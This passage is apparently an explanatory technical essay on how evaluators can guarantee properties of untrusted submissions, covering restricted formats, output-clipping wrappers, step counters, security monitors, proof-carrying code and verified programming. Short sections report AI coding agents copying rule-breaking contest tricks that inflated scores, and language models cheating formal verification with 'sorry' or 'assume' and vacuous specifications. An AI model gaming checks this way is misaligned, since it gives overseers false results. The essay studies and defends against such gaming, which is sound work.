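An entry in this format can't contain a hidden special case, because a low-degree polynomial that is wrong at any point is wrong at almost every point. With one variable, if an entry were wrong at only one point, its difference from the correct polynomial would have q − 1 roots and so a degree of at least q − 1, far above 100. In the prime contest, by contrast, an entry could be wrong on just one number in 2^64, because a program can contain an "if".

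The judge has to check that the degree is at most 100. It can do this from the text, because multiplying two formulas adds their degrees and adding two formulas gives at most the larger degree. As with any random test, the judge also has to draw the point after receiving the entry. The format rules out comparisons and branches, so a formula cannot even return the larger of two numbers.

### A policy language designed for analysis

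How much ordinary code would fit into a decidable format depends on the question being decided. In *Sub-Turing Islands in the Wild*, Barr, Binkley and colleagues (2019) measured how much code their tool can show to halt. The tool treats code as doubtful if it contains a loop or recursive call that may not end, calls a system function that may hang, or depends on the results of such code. Of more than two million methods in 1,100 Android apps, 55 percent passed, or 22 percent when very short methods and those that only read or set a value were excluded. The true shares are higher because the tool also flags some code that halts. But LOOP programs always halt too, and their correctness is undecidable, so these figures don't show how much code an evaluator could check for correctness.

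A format can also be designed for a particular job. Amazon's Cedar is a language for *authorisation policies*, the rules that determine what each user of an application may do. A rule permits or forbids a user to take an action on a resource, under conditions such as "the user owns the resource". An application allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a tool that compares two sets of policies by translating them into a formula that is true if one set allows some request that the other does not. The tool passes the formula to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula about numbers, text, sets and similar objects. If the solver finds such values, the tool turns them into a concrete request on which the policies differ. If the solver reports that none exist,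 the two sets are guaranteed to be equivalent, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024).

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. The original policy let users view and comment on their own photos and anyone's non-private PNG and JPEG files. A developer split it into three rules. The first gave owners access to their photos, the second gave everyone access to PNG and JPEG files, and the third forbade access to private files. The analysis reported that the new policies allowed less than the old one. Because a "forbid" rule overrides any permission, owners could no longer open their own private photos. Once the developer attached the exception for private files to the second rule, the tool reported that the policies were equivalent. The same comparison would find a rule that secretly gave one named user access, provided there was a trusted policy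 to compare against.

Cedar's designers made this possible by excluding general loops and side effects from policies and allowing multiplication only by constants. Groups posed another difficulty because a group can contain other groups but never itself, directly or indirectly. A solver that isn't given this rule may report a false difference that depends on team A belonging to team B and B to A. But stating the rule for every possible group makes the formulas undecidable. Cutler and colleagues observed that a policy can refer to only finitely many users, groups and resources, and that it is enough to state the rule for those.

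The restriction also limits what people can write. *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed letting a policy test whether all or any members of a set meet a condition. Cedar's developers accepted the proposal in November 2023 but rejected it in May 2024, after finding that even a revised version could not be analysed.

Cedar's analyser can give the correct answer for every policy that passes the language's type checker, whereas the eBPF verifier has to reject some safe programs. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes computer-checked proofs that five of the analyser's checks are sound and complete. On eight sets of example policies, the median time to solve a query was under 40 milliseconds. The checks share a framework that translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver and translates the solver's results back into requests. Proving the framework correct took 505 hours, compared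 with 111 hours for writing the parts that the proofs cover. The proofs for the five checks then took only 7 hours. The proofs all assume that the solver is correct, and they cover a model of the analyser written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. Amazon runs a separate version written in Rust and tests it daily against the model, so the guarantee for the production version again depends partly on sampling.

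### Programs that read their opponents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the open-source version, the players are programs that receive each other's source code before they choose. Each program then evaluates the other, and whether an arbitrary opponent will cooperate is undecidable.

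The simplest safe player cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players that look for proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it. If the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

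FairBot is a *modal agent*, a player whose choice depends only on a formula about what is provable. The formula may refer to the opponent's choices against the player itself and against simpler modal agents. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and can also prove, with the added assumption that arithmetic is consistent, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

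The logic of such formulas is decidable, unlike provability in arithmetic as a whole, so a judge can compute how two modal agents play without searching for proofs. One method evaluates the formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and treats a statement as provable at a level if it is true at every lower level. Everything counts as provable at level 0 because there is no lower level, so the assumption that arithmetic is consistent counts as false there. It counts as true at every higher level.

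| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 and above | cooperates | defects | defects |

A statement that stops being provable at one level stays unprovable at all higher levels. Each provability condition therefore changes at most once, so the computation settles after at most as many levels as there are conditions. The choice it settles on is the one the first-named player actually makes.

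Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents must treat two opponents alike if those opponents provably behave alike, so no modal agent can single out an opponent by its text. This excludes the player that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The restriction also protects JustBot, which cooperates with anyone who cooperates with FairBot. An ordinary program can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everyone else, but no modal agent can. Modal agents can still make special cases based on behaviour. For any two modal agents that do not always play alike, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

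Members of LessWrong discussed how to restrict a real tournament in which programs written in Scheme could read their opponents' source code. The rules banned reading and writing files. One participant pointed out that a program might still download code or run on a faster computer elsewhere. Another suggested that it could copy the running process and shut down any copy that produced an unfavorable result.

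One proposal was to use a minimal mathematical language and limit the number of computation steps instead of the running time. Another was to modify Brainfuck, a tiny language that can compute anything other languages can. This would replace its print command with two commands, one that prints "yes" and stops and one that prints "no" and stops, so a program could only answer yes, answer no or never answer.

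These proposals would prevent a program from interfering with the tournament, but they do not make its strategy easy to predict. Without a step limit, it is undecidable which opponents a Brainfuck program answers with "yes". With a fixed limit, a program can read only a limited part of its opponent's source, so trying every case would decide the question, but there are far too many cases to try. The question can be answered much faster for modal agents because their format also restricts how a program may use what it reads.

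### The formats compared

| Format | What a judge can decide | Cost | What the format cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite tables | Whether every row is right | One comparison per row | Tasks with unlimited inputs |
| Finite automata | Equivalence | At most the product of the numbers of states, for each input symbol | Matching brackets to any depth |
| Presburger formulas | Truth of every statement, including equivalence | At least doubly exponential in the worst case | Multiplying two inputs |
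| LOOP programs without nested loops | Equivalence | NP-complete to find a difference | Multiplying two inputs |
| LOOP programs with one level of nesting | Not equivalence | No algorithm exists | Few ordinary tasks |
| Polynomials of degree at most 100, modulo 2^61 − 1 | Equality, with an error probability below 5 in 10^17 per random point | One evaluation per point | Comparisons and branches |
| Cedar policies | Equivalence, and whether one policy allows more than another | Usually milliseconds on published examples | Testing a condition on every member of a set |
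| Modal agents | How any two of them play | At most one level for each provability condition | Recognising an opponent by its text |

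## Formats that guarantee a property by construction

Most of the formats in the last comparison make a question decidable by excluding some functions. For some properties, an evaluator can get a guarantee without excluding any, because the format needs only one program for each function, not every program that computes it.

A format *loses nothing* for a semantic property if it meets two conditions:

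1. Every program in the format has the property.
2. For every computable function with the property, some program in the format computes it.

A machine must be able to tell whether a program belongs to a restricted format. The evaluator then only has to check that a submission is in the format, not decide whether arbitrary code has the property. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because even a format that can express every function computed by programs with the property leaves out many of those programs.

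### Clipping outputs to a range

The usual way to build such a format is with a *wrapper*, code that the evaluator puts around a submission to force its behaviour into an allowed range. The wrapped program must always have the property, and wrapping a program that already has it must not change the function it computes. If both conditions hold, wrapped programs can compute every function that programs with the property can. Submitters may send in any program, since the evaluator can add the wrapper.

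Suppose a contest asks for a program that estimates a percentage, and the software that uses the result fails on numbers outside 0 to 100. The evaluator can wrap each submission like this:

```
wrapped(x):
    y = submission(x)
    if y < 0:    return 0
    if y > 100:  return 100
    return y
```

The wrapper changes an output of 250 to 100 but leaves outputs of 12, 57.5 and 100 unchanged. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine which submissions would ever leave the range on their own, but the wrapper makes that check unnecessary.

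If the submission hangs, the wrapped program hangs too. The wrapper therefore guarantees that any number the program returns is within the range, but not that the program will return a number.

A wrapper can also enforce a rule that connects the outputs for different inputs. Suppose a program computes the tax on an income of n, the tax must never fall as income rises, and all submissions halt. The wrapper runs the submission on every whole number from 0 to n, which takes n + 1 runs instead of one, and returns the largest result. Outputs of 3, 5, 4 and 9 become 3, 5, 5 and 9, while outputs that never fall are unchanged.

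A permitted output can still be wrong. When the submission returned 250, the right answer may have been 31. In the prime contest, a wrapper can ensure every answer is "prime" or "composite", but it doesn't catch the planted error. A wrapper can guarantee full correctness below 2^64 by ignoring the submission and running the Baillie-PSW test. This meets both conditions, because only one function on that range is correct, but it makes the contest pointless. Wrappers are useful when many functions have the required property and the owner wants the submitter to choose among them.

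### Adding a step counter

A program runs in *polynomial time* if there are fixed numbers a and k such that it takes at most a·n^k + a steps on every input of length n. Theorists often use this as a rough definition of "reasonably fast". A format can guarantee that every program written in it runs in polynomial time and still express every function that can be computed in polynomial time.

The submitter sends a program together with values for a and k. The evaluator's wrapper runs the program and counts its steps. If the count reaches a·n^k + a, where n is the input length, before the program finishes, the wrapper stops it and returns a default answer. Such a *clocked program* always runs in polynomial time, since the counting adds little work. If a function is computable in polynomial time, some program computes it within a limit of this form, and the clock never interrupts that program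 when it is submitted with the matching a and k. Clocked programs therefore compute exactly the functions computable in polynomial time.

With a = 1,000, k = 3 and "composite" as the default answer, the prime contest allows about 262 million steps on a 64-bit number. That is too few for trial division on a large prime, so the clock would cut it off and wrongly return "composite". The Baillie-PSW test would finish easily. A submitter could set a to ten billion so that trial division finishes on 64-bit numbers, but on 128-bit numbers the limit would be about 2 × 10^16 steps, and trial division can need 2 × 10^19.

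No algorithm can identify exactly which programs run in polynomial time. For any machine M and input i, we can write a program that, on an input of length n, runs M on i for n steps. If M halts within those n steps, the program counts to 2^n before returning 0. Otherwise, it returns 0 immediately. The program therefore runs in polynomial time exactly when M never halts on i. Since no procedure can confirm every case in which a machine never halts, none can confirm that a program runs in polynomial time whenever it does.

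The evaluator also can't relieve the submitter of choosing a and k. Suppose a procedure R could turn any program into one that runs in polynomial time, without changing what a program computes if it already runs in polynomial time. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program P that applies R to its own text, runs the resulting program R(P) on its input and returns a different answer. R(P) runs in polynomial time, so P does too. R should then have preserved what P computes, but P and R(P) disagree on every input, so no such R exists.

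Honest submitters therefore have to know a limit on their own programs' running time. Most programmers can work one out. But if a program runs in polynomial time and nobody can establish a bound, there may be no known way to submit its function, even though the format can express it.

### Forecasts whose probabilities must add up

Contests for forecasters often use the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the forecasting site bases its scores on this one because forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they believe. When the outcome is a number on a continuous scale, the forecast is a *density*, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of that interval. The score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome. All of this assumes that the total area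 under the curve is 1.

Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1, officials publish it to two decimal places, and a submitted program returns the height of its forecast's probability density curve at any point. A program written to cheat returns 1 at most points, but 1,000,000 within one ten-millionth of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. Each of these 99 spikes has an area of 0.2, so the total area is about 20.8. An evaluator that averages the height at 1,000 random points will miss every spike 98 percent of the time, and will then calculate the area as exactly 1. If the outcome is any of the 99 values, the program scores ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, while a flat forecast scores 0.

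Limiting a density's height reduces the gain from inflating it but doesn't remove that gain. The logarithmic score for densities has no maximum in theory, so Metaculus keeps their height between 0.01 and about 35. With such a cap, a program that returned 35 everywhere would still score 3.6 points on every question if the evaluator didn't ensure that the area under the density was 1.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by writing the outcome in binary, which takes seven bits for two decimal places, and asking about one bit at a time. The program receives the earlier bits and returns the probability that the next one is 1. The wrapper changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, and uses 1/2 if the program doesn't return a number within a step limit. The probability that the next bit is 0 is 1 minus the resulting value, and the probability of a complete outcome is the product of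 the probabilities of its bits.

In a two-bit case, the program returns 0.8 for the first bit. For the second bit, it returns 1.7 if the first bit is 1 and runs out of time if the first bit is 0.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 × 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 00 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |

The four probabilities add up to 1. Without the clipping, the outcome 11 would have received 1.36. Each new bit splits the probability of the string so far into shares p and 1 − p, so the total stays at 1 for any number of bits. A program can still contain special cases, but it can raise the probability of one outcome only by lowering that of others.

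This format can prevent a submitter from giving some forecasts exactly. A forecaster who has a density in mind needs areas under the curve, not heights. The first answer, for example, is the area over the upper half of the range. A program that can compute the heights but not the areas has to approximate. The step limit can also exclude forecasts. With seven bits there are only 127 different questions, so a table can hold any forecast whose probabilities the submitter can write out exactly, and a limit that leaves time to read the table excludes none of them. For sequences of unlimited length, some forecasts take longer to compute than any limit the evaluator fixes in advance.

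Tighter clipping also lowers the scores of forecasters who correctly hold more extreme beliefs. Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, which prevents infinitely bad scores. Someone who correctly believes that an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance must then enter 1 in 1,000, and loses about 0.0007 points per question on average.

Finally, the program's answer must depend only on the earlier bits. The evaluator has to withhold the later ones until it has the answer.

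### A contest in which submissions did their own arithmetic

In 2026 OpenAI ran a public contest, Parameter Golf, for the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes on specified hardware. OpenAI scored each model by the average number of bits it needs per byte of unseen text. This is a logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, and the best valid entries reached about 1.06.

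Some entries claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a blog history of the contest, traces these scores to invalid probabilities. The entries mixed a language model's predictions with those of an older compression method that predicts single bytes. The language model predicted tokens, which are pieces of text that may be several bytes long. To convert a token of n bytes and probability p, the entries gave each of its bytes a probability of p^(1/n). Suppose there are four possible tokens, each two bytes long with probability 0.25, and no two begin with the same byte. Each first byte then gets a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the four probabilities sum to 2 instead of 1. With valid probabilities, the mixture did worse than the baseline.

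Such errors spread quickly. Most participants used AI coding agents, and OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that when entries outside the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea. On busy days hundreds of submissions arrived, too many for people to inspect, so OpenAI built a bot to flag suspicious ones for human review. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed 1,478 submissions with usable scores and excluded 48 with claimed scores below 0.9 because they suspected test data had leaked into them. OpenAI had not verified any of the scores below 1.0.

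The next-bit format would have blocked the inflated sums. An evaluator could also prevent them by accepting one weight for each possible token, replacing negative weights with 0 and dividing by the total itself. If the evaluator gave entries only the earlier text, it would also have blocked a second fault in the blog history, in which entries consulted the token they were predicting. Neither measure would have stopped the last day's problem, which was that a widely copied script had left 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents in the training data. Those models could return valid probabilities and still score too well because they had already seen most of the text.

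### What monitors and rewriters can enforce

Computer security has a general theory of which rules a wrapper can enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps as it runs and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the current run so far, and Schneider proved that it can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules that some bad thing never happens, where every violation shows up after finitely many steps and later steps cannot undo it.

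"The program sends no messages after reading a file" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by remembering whether the program has read a file. "A customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because the program could still deliver it later. A rule against revealing secret data isn't one either, since what an output reveals depends on what the program would have done in other runs. The same is true of the rule that tax must not fall as income rises, because whether a tax of 4 breaks it depends on the tax on a lower income.

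A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a certain number of seconds, which a monitor can't enforce because time keeps passing after it stops the program. If the rule counts execution steps instead, stopping the program does prevent the violation. This is one reason to build a clocked format with a step counter rather than a stopwatch, which may also give different results on a busy machine. The monitor also needs protection from the program, because a submission that could reset its own step counter would have no limit.

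Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, extended the theory to mechanisms that rewrite a program before it runs. They set the same two conditions as for a wrapper: the rewritten program must always obey the rule, and a program that already obeys the rule must stay equivalent to the original after rewriting. In their model, static analysis must give a correct verdict on every program, so it enforces exactly the decidable rules. Rewriting can enforce all of these except a rule that no program satisfies, and it can also enforce some undecidable rules.

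One of their examples is a secret file in a directory that untrusted programs may list. The rule is that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file did not exist. Checking this for arbitrary code would mean comparing its behaviour with and without the file, which is undecidable, and no monitor can enforce the rule either. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that every directory listing omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

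Hamlen and colleagues prove that if one could always tell whether rewriting had changed a program's behaviour, one could decide whether the program obeys the rule, by rewriting it and checking for a change. So an evaluator that clips outputs can use the wrapped program safely, but it generally can't identify cheats this way, because it can't find out whether the original submission would ever have left the range.

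No rewriter can enforce the rule "halts on at least one input". Suppose one could. Given any program M, we write a program N that takes a number j and an input x, runs M on x for j steps, halts if M has halted and otherwise loops forever. The rewritten version of N must halt on some pair of j and x, and we can find such a pair by trying all pairs in parallel. We then run M on that x for j steps. If M halts, it halts on at least one input. If it doesn't, N loops on a pair where its rewritten version halts, so rewriting changed N's behaviour. Since the rewriter preserves the behaviour of programs that obey the rule, N must have broken it, which means that M halts on no input. We could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts on any input, which no algorithm can do.

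These guarantees depend on the rewriter being free of bugs. Hamlen's dissertation describes a system that rewrites code for Microsoft's .NET platform and adds a formal proof that the rewritten code satisfies the rule.

### No format contains exactly the total functions

An owner might want to guarantee that every submission halts on every input, without losing anything. The argument against the procedure R also rules out a wrapper for this if we replace "runs in polynomial time" with "halts on every input". A *diagonal argument* rules out every other mechanically recognisable format.

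Suppose a machine can recognise the format and all programs in it are total. Go through all texts in order of length, keep those in the format, and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Now define a function d whose value at n is one more than the output of program n on input n. If the list began with programs for 0, n + 5 and n², the first values would be:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
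| Program 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Program 1 | 5 | **6** | 7 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| d | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The function d is computable because a machine can find program n and run it, and it is total because every program in the format halts. But d differs from every program n on input n, so no program in the format computes it. Adding a program for d creates a larger format, and the same argument then gives another total computable function that no program in the larger format computes.

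The argument does not apply to the set of all programs, because program n may hang on input n. In that case d has no value at n, and there is no contradiction. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) conclude more generally that a language able to describe arbitrarily complex computations must also be able to describe infinite ones.

The argument applies to the primitive recursive functions, the clocked programs, and the functions that standard arithmetic can prove total, which Hoyrup gives as another class that a machine can list. Clocked programs still compute every polynomial-time function, and their d is no exception because it takes longer than polynomial time to compute. A format that guarantees totality does leave out a function with the property, since its d is total. This rarely matters in a contest, because the functions that LOOP programs can't compute are too slow for any practical time limit.

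### The price in program length

Even when a restricted format can express a function, the shortest program for it in that format may be far longer than an ordinary program. Manuel Blum proved this in *On the Size of Machines* (1967) for any recognisable format whose programs are all total and compute infinitely many different functions. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some ordinary program of length m computes a function that the format can express only with programs longer than f(m).

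We can construct q with Kleene's theorem. The program q obtains its own text and computes its length m. It then searches the format for a program r that differs from each of the format's programs of length f(m) or less on at least one input. Such an r exists because there are only finitely many of those short programs and the format computes infinitely many functions. Confirming that r qualifies takes finitely many comparisons of outputs, and each comparison finishes because the programs are total. The program q then runs r on its input, so q computes the same function as r, which no program in the format of length f(m) or less computes.

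If q is 2,000 characters long and f(m) is 2^m, every program in the format that computes the same function as q has more than 2^2000 characters. That number has 603 digits, so no computer could store such a program.

In the clocked format, the extra length comes from writing down a. The search in q takes the same number of steps for every input, so q runs in polynomial time and its author could submit it with a clock. But a would have to be large enough to cover the search, and writing it down would take more characters than any computer could hold.

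Blum's theorem shows that such functions exist, but not that ordinary tasks are among them. Adding a clock to a typical sorting program takes one line and two small numbers. The theorem matters most to an evaluator that also limits the length of submissions, because a function with an ordinary program within the limit may have no program that short in the restricted format. Blum's theorem in this form doesn't apply to clipping, because clipping's format includes programs that hang, and the wrapper adds the same few lines to every submission.

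## Programs submitted together with proofs

An evaluator can also require submitters to prove that their programs meet the specification. The submitter does the harder work of finding the proof, and the evaluator checks it mechanically. Necula and Lee designed the best-known scheme of this kind, *proof-carrying code*, for operating systems that accept machine code from untrusted users (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996).

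### How proof-carrying code works

The system's owner first publishes a *safety policy*. It contains a precondition, which describes what will be true when the program starts, and the axioms and logical rules that proofs may use. It also contains a *verification-condition generator*, a procedure that turns a program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.

In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each user. A user's program may read both but may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0. The sample program adds 1 to the data word if the tag is not 0. The generator works backwards from the last instruction. The write instruction produces the condition "this address may be written". The branch before it skips the write when the tag is 0, so the condition becomes "if the tag is not 0, this address may be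 written". Each read adds the condition that its address may be read. The precondition grants exactly these permissions, so the proof is short.

The submitter runs the generator, proves the formula, and sends the program with the proof. The owner runs the generator again on the received program and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. Without this second run, a submitter could attach a valid proof about some other program. Changing the code afterwards almost always changes the formula, so the proof no longer establishes it. If the proof is still valid, the altered code also obeys the policy. A digital signature does not provide this guarantee, because people can also sign unsafe programs.

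Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The filters had 8 to 47 instructions and took up 385 to 1,024 bytes with their proofs. Each proof needed checking only once, which took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters then ran without further checks, about ten times faster than equivalent filters that the kernel interpreted and checked as they ran.

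### A loop and its invariant

None of those filters contains a loop. Loops are harder because the generator cannot work backwards through an unknown number of repetitions. The submitter therefore supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the loop test. Take this program, where n is a whole number that is not negative:

```
read n
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
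    s = s + 2*i + 1
    i = i + 1
return s
```

The specification says that the program returns n². It does so by adding the first n odd numbers, so for n = 3 it computes 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The submitter's invariant is "s = i² and i ≤ n", and the generator produces three conditions:

| What the condition covers | Formula | Reason it is true |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival at the loop | If n ≥ 0, then 0 = 0² and 0 ≤ n | Immediate |
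| One trip round the loop | If s = i² and i < n, then s + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)² and i + 1 ≤ n | (i + 1)² = i² + 2i + 1, and i and n are whole numbers |
| Leaving the loop | If s = i², i ≤ n and i ≥ n, then s = n² | i must equal n |

The three conditions cover every n, but they don't prove that the loop ends. Necula and Lee's theorem also guarantees the final result only if the program halts. Their packet filters always halt because they can only jump forward. To prove that this loop halts, the submitter can show that n − i falls by 1 on every iteration and never goes below 0.

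Suppose the submitter now inserts a special case before the loop so that the program returns 0 when n is 3,825,123,056,546,413,051. The generator follows that branch as well and adds the condition "if n = 3,825,123,056,546,413,051, then 0 = n²". This condition is false, so it can't be proved in a sound system, and the evaluator doesn't have to search for the special case or guess the number.

In the prime contest, trial division is easy to prove correct using the invariant that no number from 2 to d − 1 divides n, where d is the next divisor to try. The Baillie-PSW test is much harder to prove correct, because every known argument for its correctness below 2^64 relies on the exhaustive computation. A proof would have to reproduce that computation, or the owner would have to accept its result as an axiom.

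### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a finite list of steps. Each step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of the published rules. One rule, for example, allows the conclusion "A" from "A and B", and the checker rejects any step that uses this rule to conclude something else. The checker always finishes, so it is decidable whether a given list is a valid proof of a given formula. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C code.

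It is undecidable whether a formula of the kind their generator produces has a proof. A submitter could try all possible proofs in order of length, but if none works, the search never ends. Cousot and colleagues trace the distinction between checking a proof and finding one to Leibniz.

In practice, the invariants are the hardest part to find. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* gives a function that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant only had to state the type of value in each register, and simple rules were enough to find it. For stronger properties, people often have to help. Necula and Lee wrote the invariants by hand for a checksum routine of 39 instructions. A submitter can also change the program to make the proof easier. For example, testing that an index lies inside a table takes a little time on every run, but makes it easy to prove that the lookup is safe.

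Necula and Lee warn that a proof can be exponentially longer than its program, especially when the program has a long series of conditional branches, though this did not happen in any of their examples. Adding invariants between the branches splits the proof into shorter pieces.

### Correct programs without proofs

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with checkable proofs and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Some of these statements are claims that a program is correct. For example, some correct primality tests for inputs of any size have no proof of correctness. If they all had one, an evaluator could confirm any correct test by listing proofs until it found the right one, but the Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that no procedure can confirm them all.

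Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, gives a concrete example:

```
entry(n):
    check every proof of at most n characters
    if one of them proves 0 = 1:  answer "composite"
    otherwise:  answer whether n is prime, by trial division
```

If the system is consistent, it contains no proof of 0 = 1, and the entry is right on every number. If it did contain such a proof, the entry would be wrong on every prime at least as large as the proof's length. So if the system could prove the entry correct, it could also prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

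The contest rejects this program but can still accept trial division, which computes the same function and has a proof. Requiring proofs excludes a function only if no program that computes it has a proof. This happens when the policy requires programs to halt on every input, because some total functions have no provably total program, by the diagonal argument in the last section.

Honest contestants are unlikely to run into this limit. They usually have a reason to think their program works, and a proof is that reason written out in full, though writing it can take far longer than writing the program.

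### Specifications that are too weak

Once the evaluator requires a proof, a cheating submitter can look for gaps in the specification instead. Suppose a contest asks for a sorting program, and the specification says only that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets it and is easy to prove correct. The obvious repairs leave gaps of their own:

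| Specification | A cheating output for the input 3, 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| The output is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| As above, and every output item occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| The output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input | None, because only 1, 2, 3, 3 is allowed |

The risk of a loophole is greatest when the submitter also writes the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

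They also measured how much the proofs in one existing system covered. In their reproduction of it, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to solve HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of 1,640 attempts, but only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs had any *postcondition*, a statement about the result that the verifier must prove. For the rest, the verifier confirmed properties such as termination, but no general statement about the answers. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, though this measure may be too strict, because a postcondition written out in full inside the program can be just as good.

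Vempaty and colleagues built a system, VCG, to reject programs without such a reference, but 11.5 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8 percent on another. A weak specification is the most likely explanation, but an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also cause these failures.

The first remedy is for the evaluator's owner to write the specification. This can often be a slow but obvious program whose answers every submission must match, such as trial division in the prime contest. The owner can also test the specification itself. VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust programs, turns each postcondition into a small program and runs it on both right and wrong outputs. A postcondition that accepts a wrong output is too weak. Trying an empty list would have exposed the flaw in the first sorting specification. This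 is point sampling again, but the owner tests one specification instead of every submission, and the submitter has no part in writing it.

### False assumptions and faulty checkers

A proof also depends on its assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if no input can satisfy the precondition, every program can be proved correct. The owner can guard against this by finding an input that satisfies the precondition and by checking the precondition before each run.

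Submitters must not be able to add assumptions of their own. Verus, a verifier for Rust, has an "assume" command for unfinished work, and assuming something false makes everything after it provable. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) searched their models' submissions for these commands, and for other ways they had seen the models cheat, before running the verifier.

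A proof also assumes a particular description of the machine. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) shows two nearly identical programs for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 30, the Haskell version prints the correct 33-digit number, but the OCaml version prints 458793068007522304 because ordinary OCaml integers have a fixed width and wrap around. A proof about whole numbers of any size therefore applies to the Haskell program but not the OCaml one. The proof for the loop that computes n² has the same limitation on a 64-bit machine, where the result no longer fits once n reaches 2^32.

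Necula and Lee's rules describe 64-bit arithmetic with wraparound but leave out the processor's cache, timing and interrupts. That was reasonable for a policy about memory access. A policy against leaking secrets would also need rules that cover timing, because a program can reveal a secret through how long it takes to run. A more detailed model covers more but is harder to get right, and the owner would have to test it against the real machine.

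The checker can also contain mistakes. The main defence is to keep it small, and Necula and Lee point out that programmers who distrust their checker can write one themselves. But a small checker can still have bugs, and *Keel* reported 13 in a kernel proof checker. Sun and Su, in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, propose enforcing safety while the program runs, so that a mistake in the verifier alone does not let an unsafe program do damage. This brings back some of the run-time checking that proofs were supposed to replace.

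### What proofs cost

For a long time, full proofs took too much work for all but a few projects. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, reported in 2009 that its proof had taken about 20 person-years. The effort can be worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, helped Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12 percent.

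Language models have made proofs of small programs much easier to produce. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and used the 10,868 that passed their quality checks for experiments on *vericoding*, in which a model receives a specification and must write both a program and a proof. For most tasks, each model had five attempts, and it received the error messages after each failure.

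DafnyBench is an easier test because the program and its specification are given, and the model only has to restore the missing proof hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result in the original study was about 68 percent, and that the best single model in a later evaluation reached about 89 percent. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro that solved 725 of the 782 tasks.

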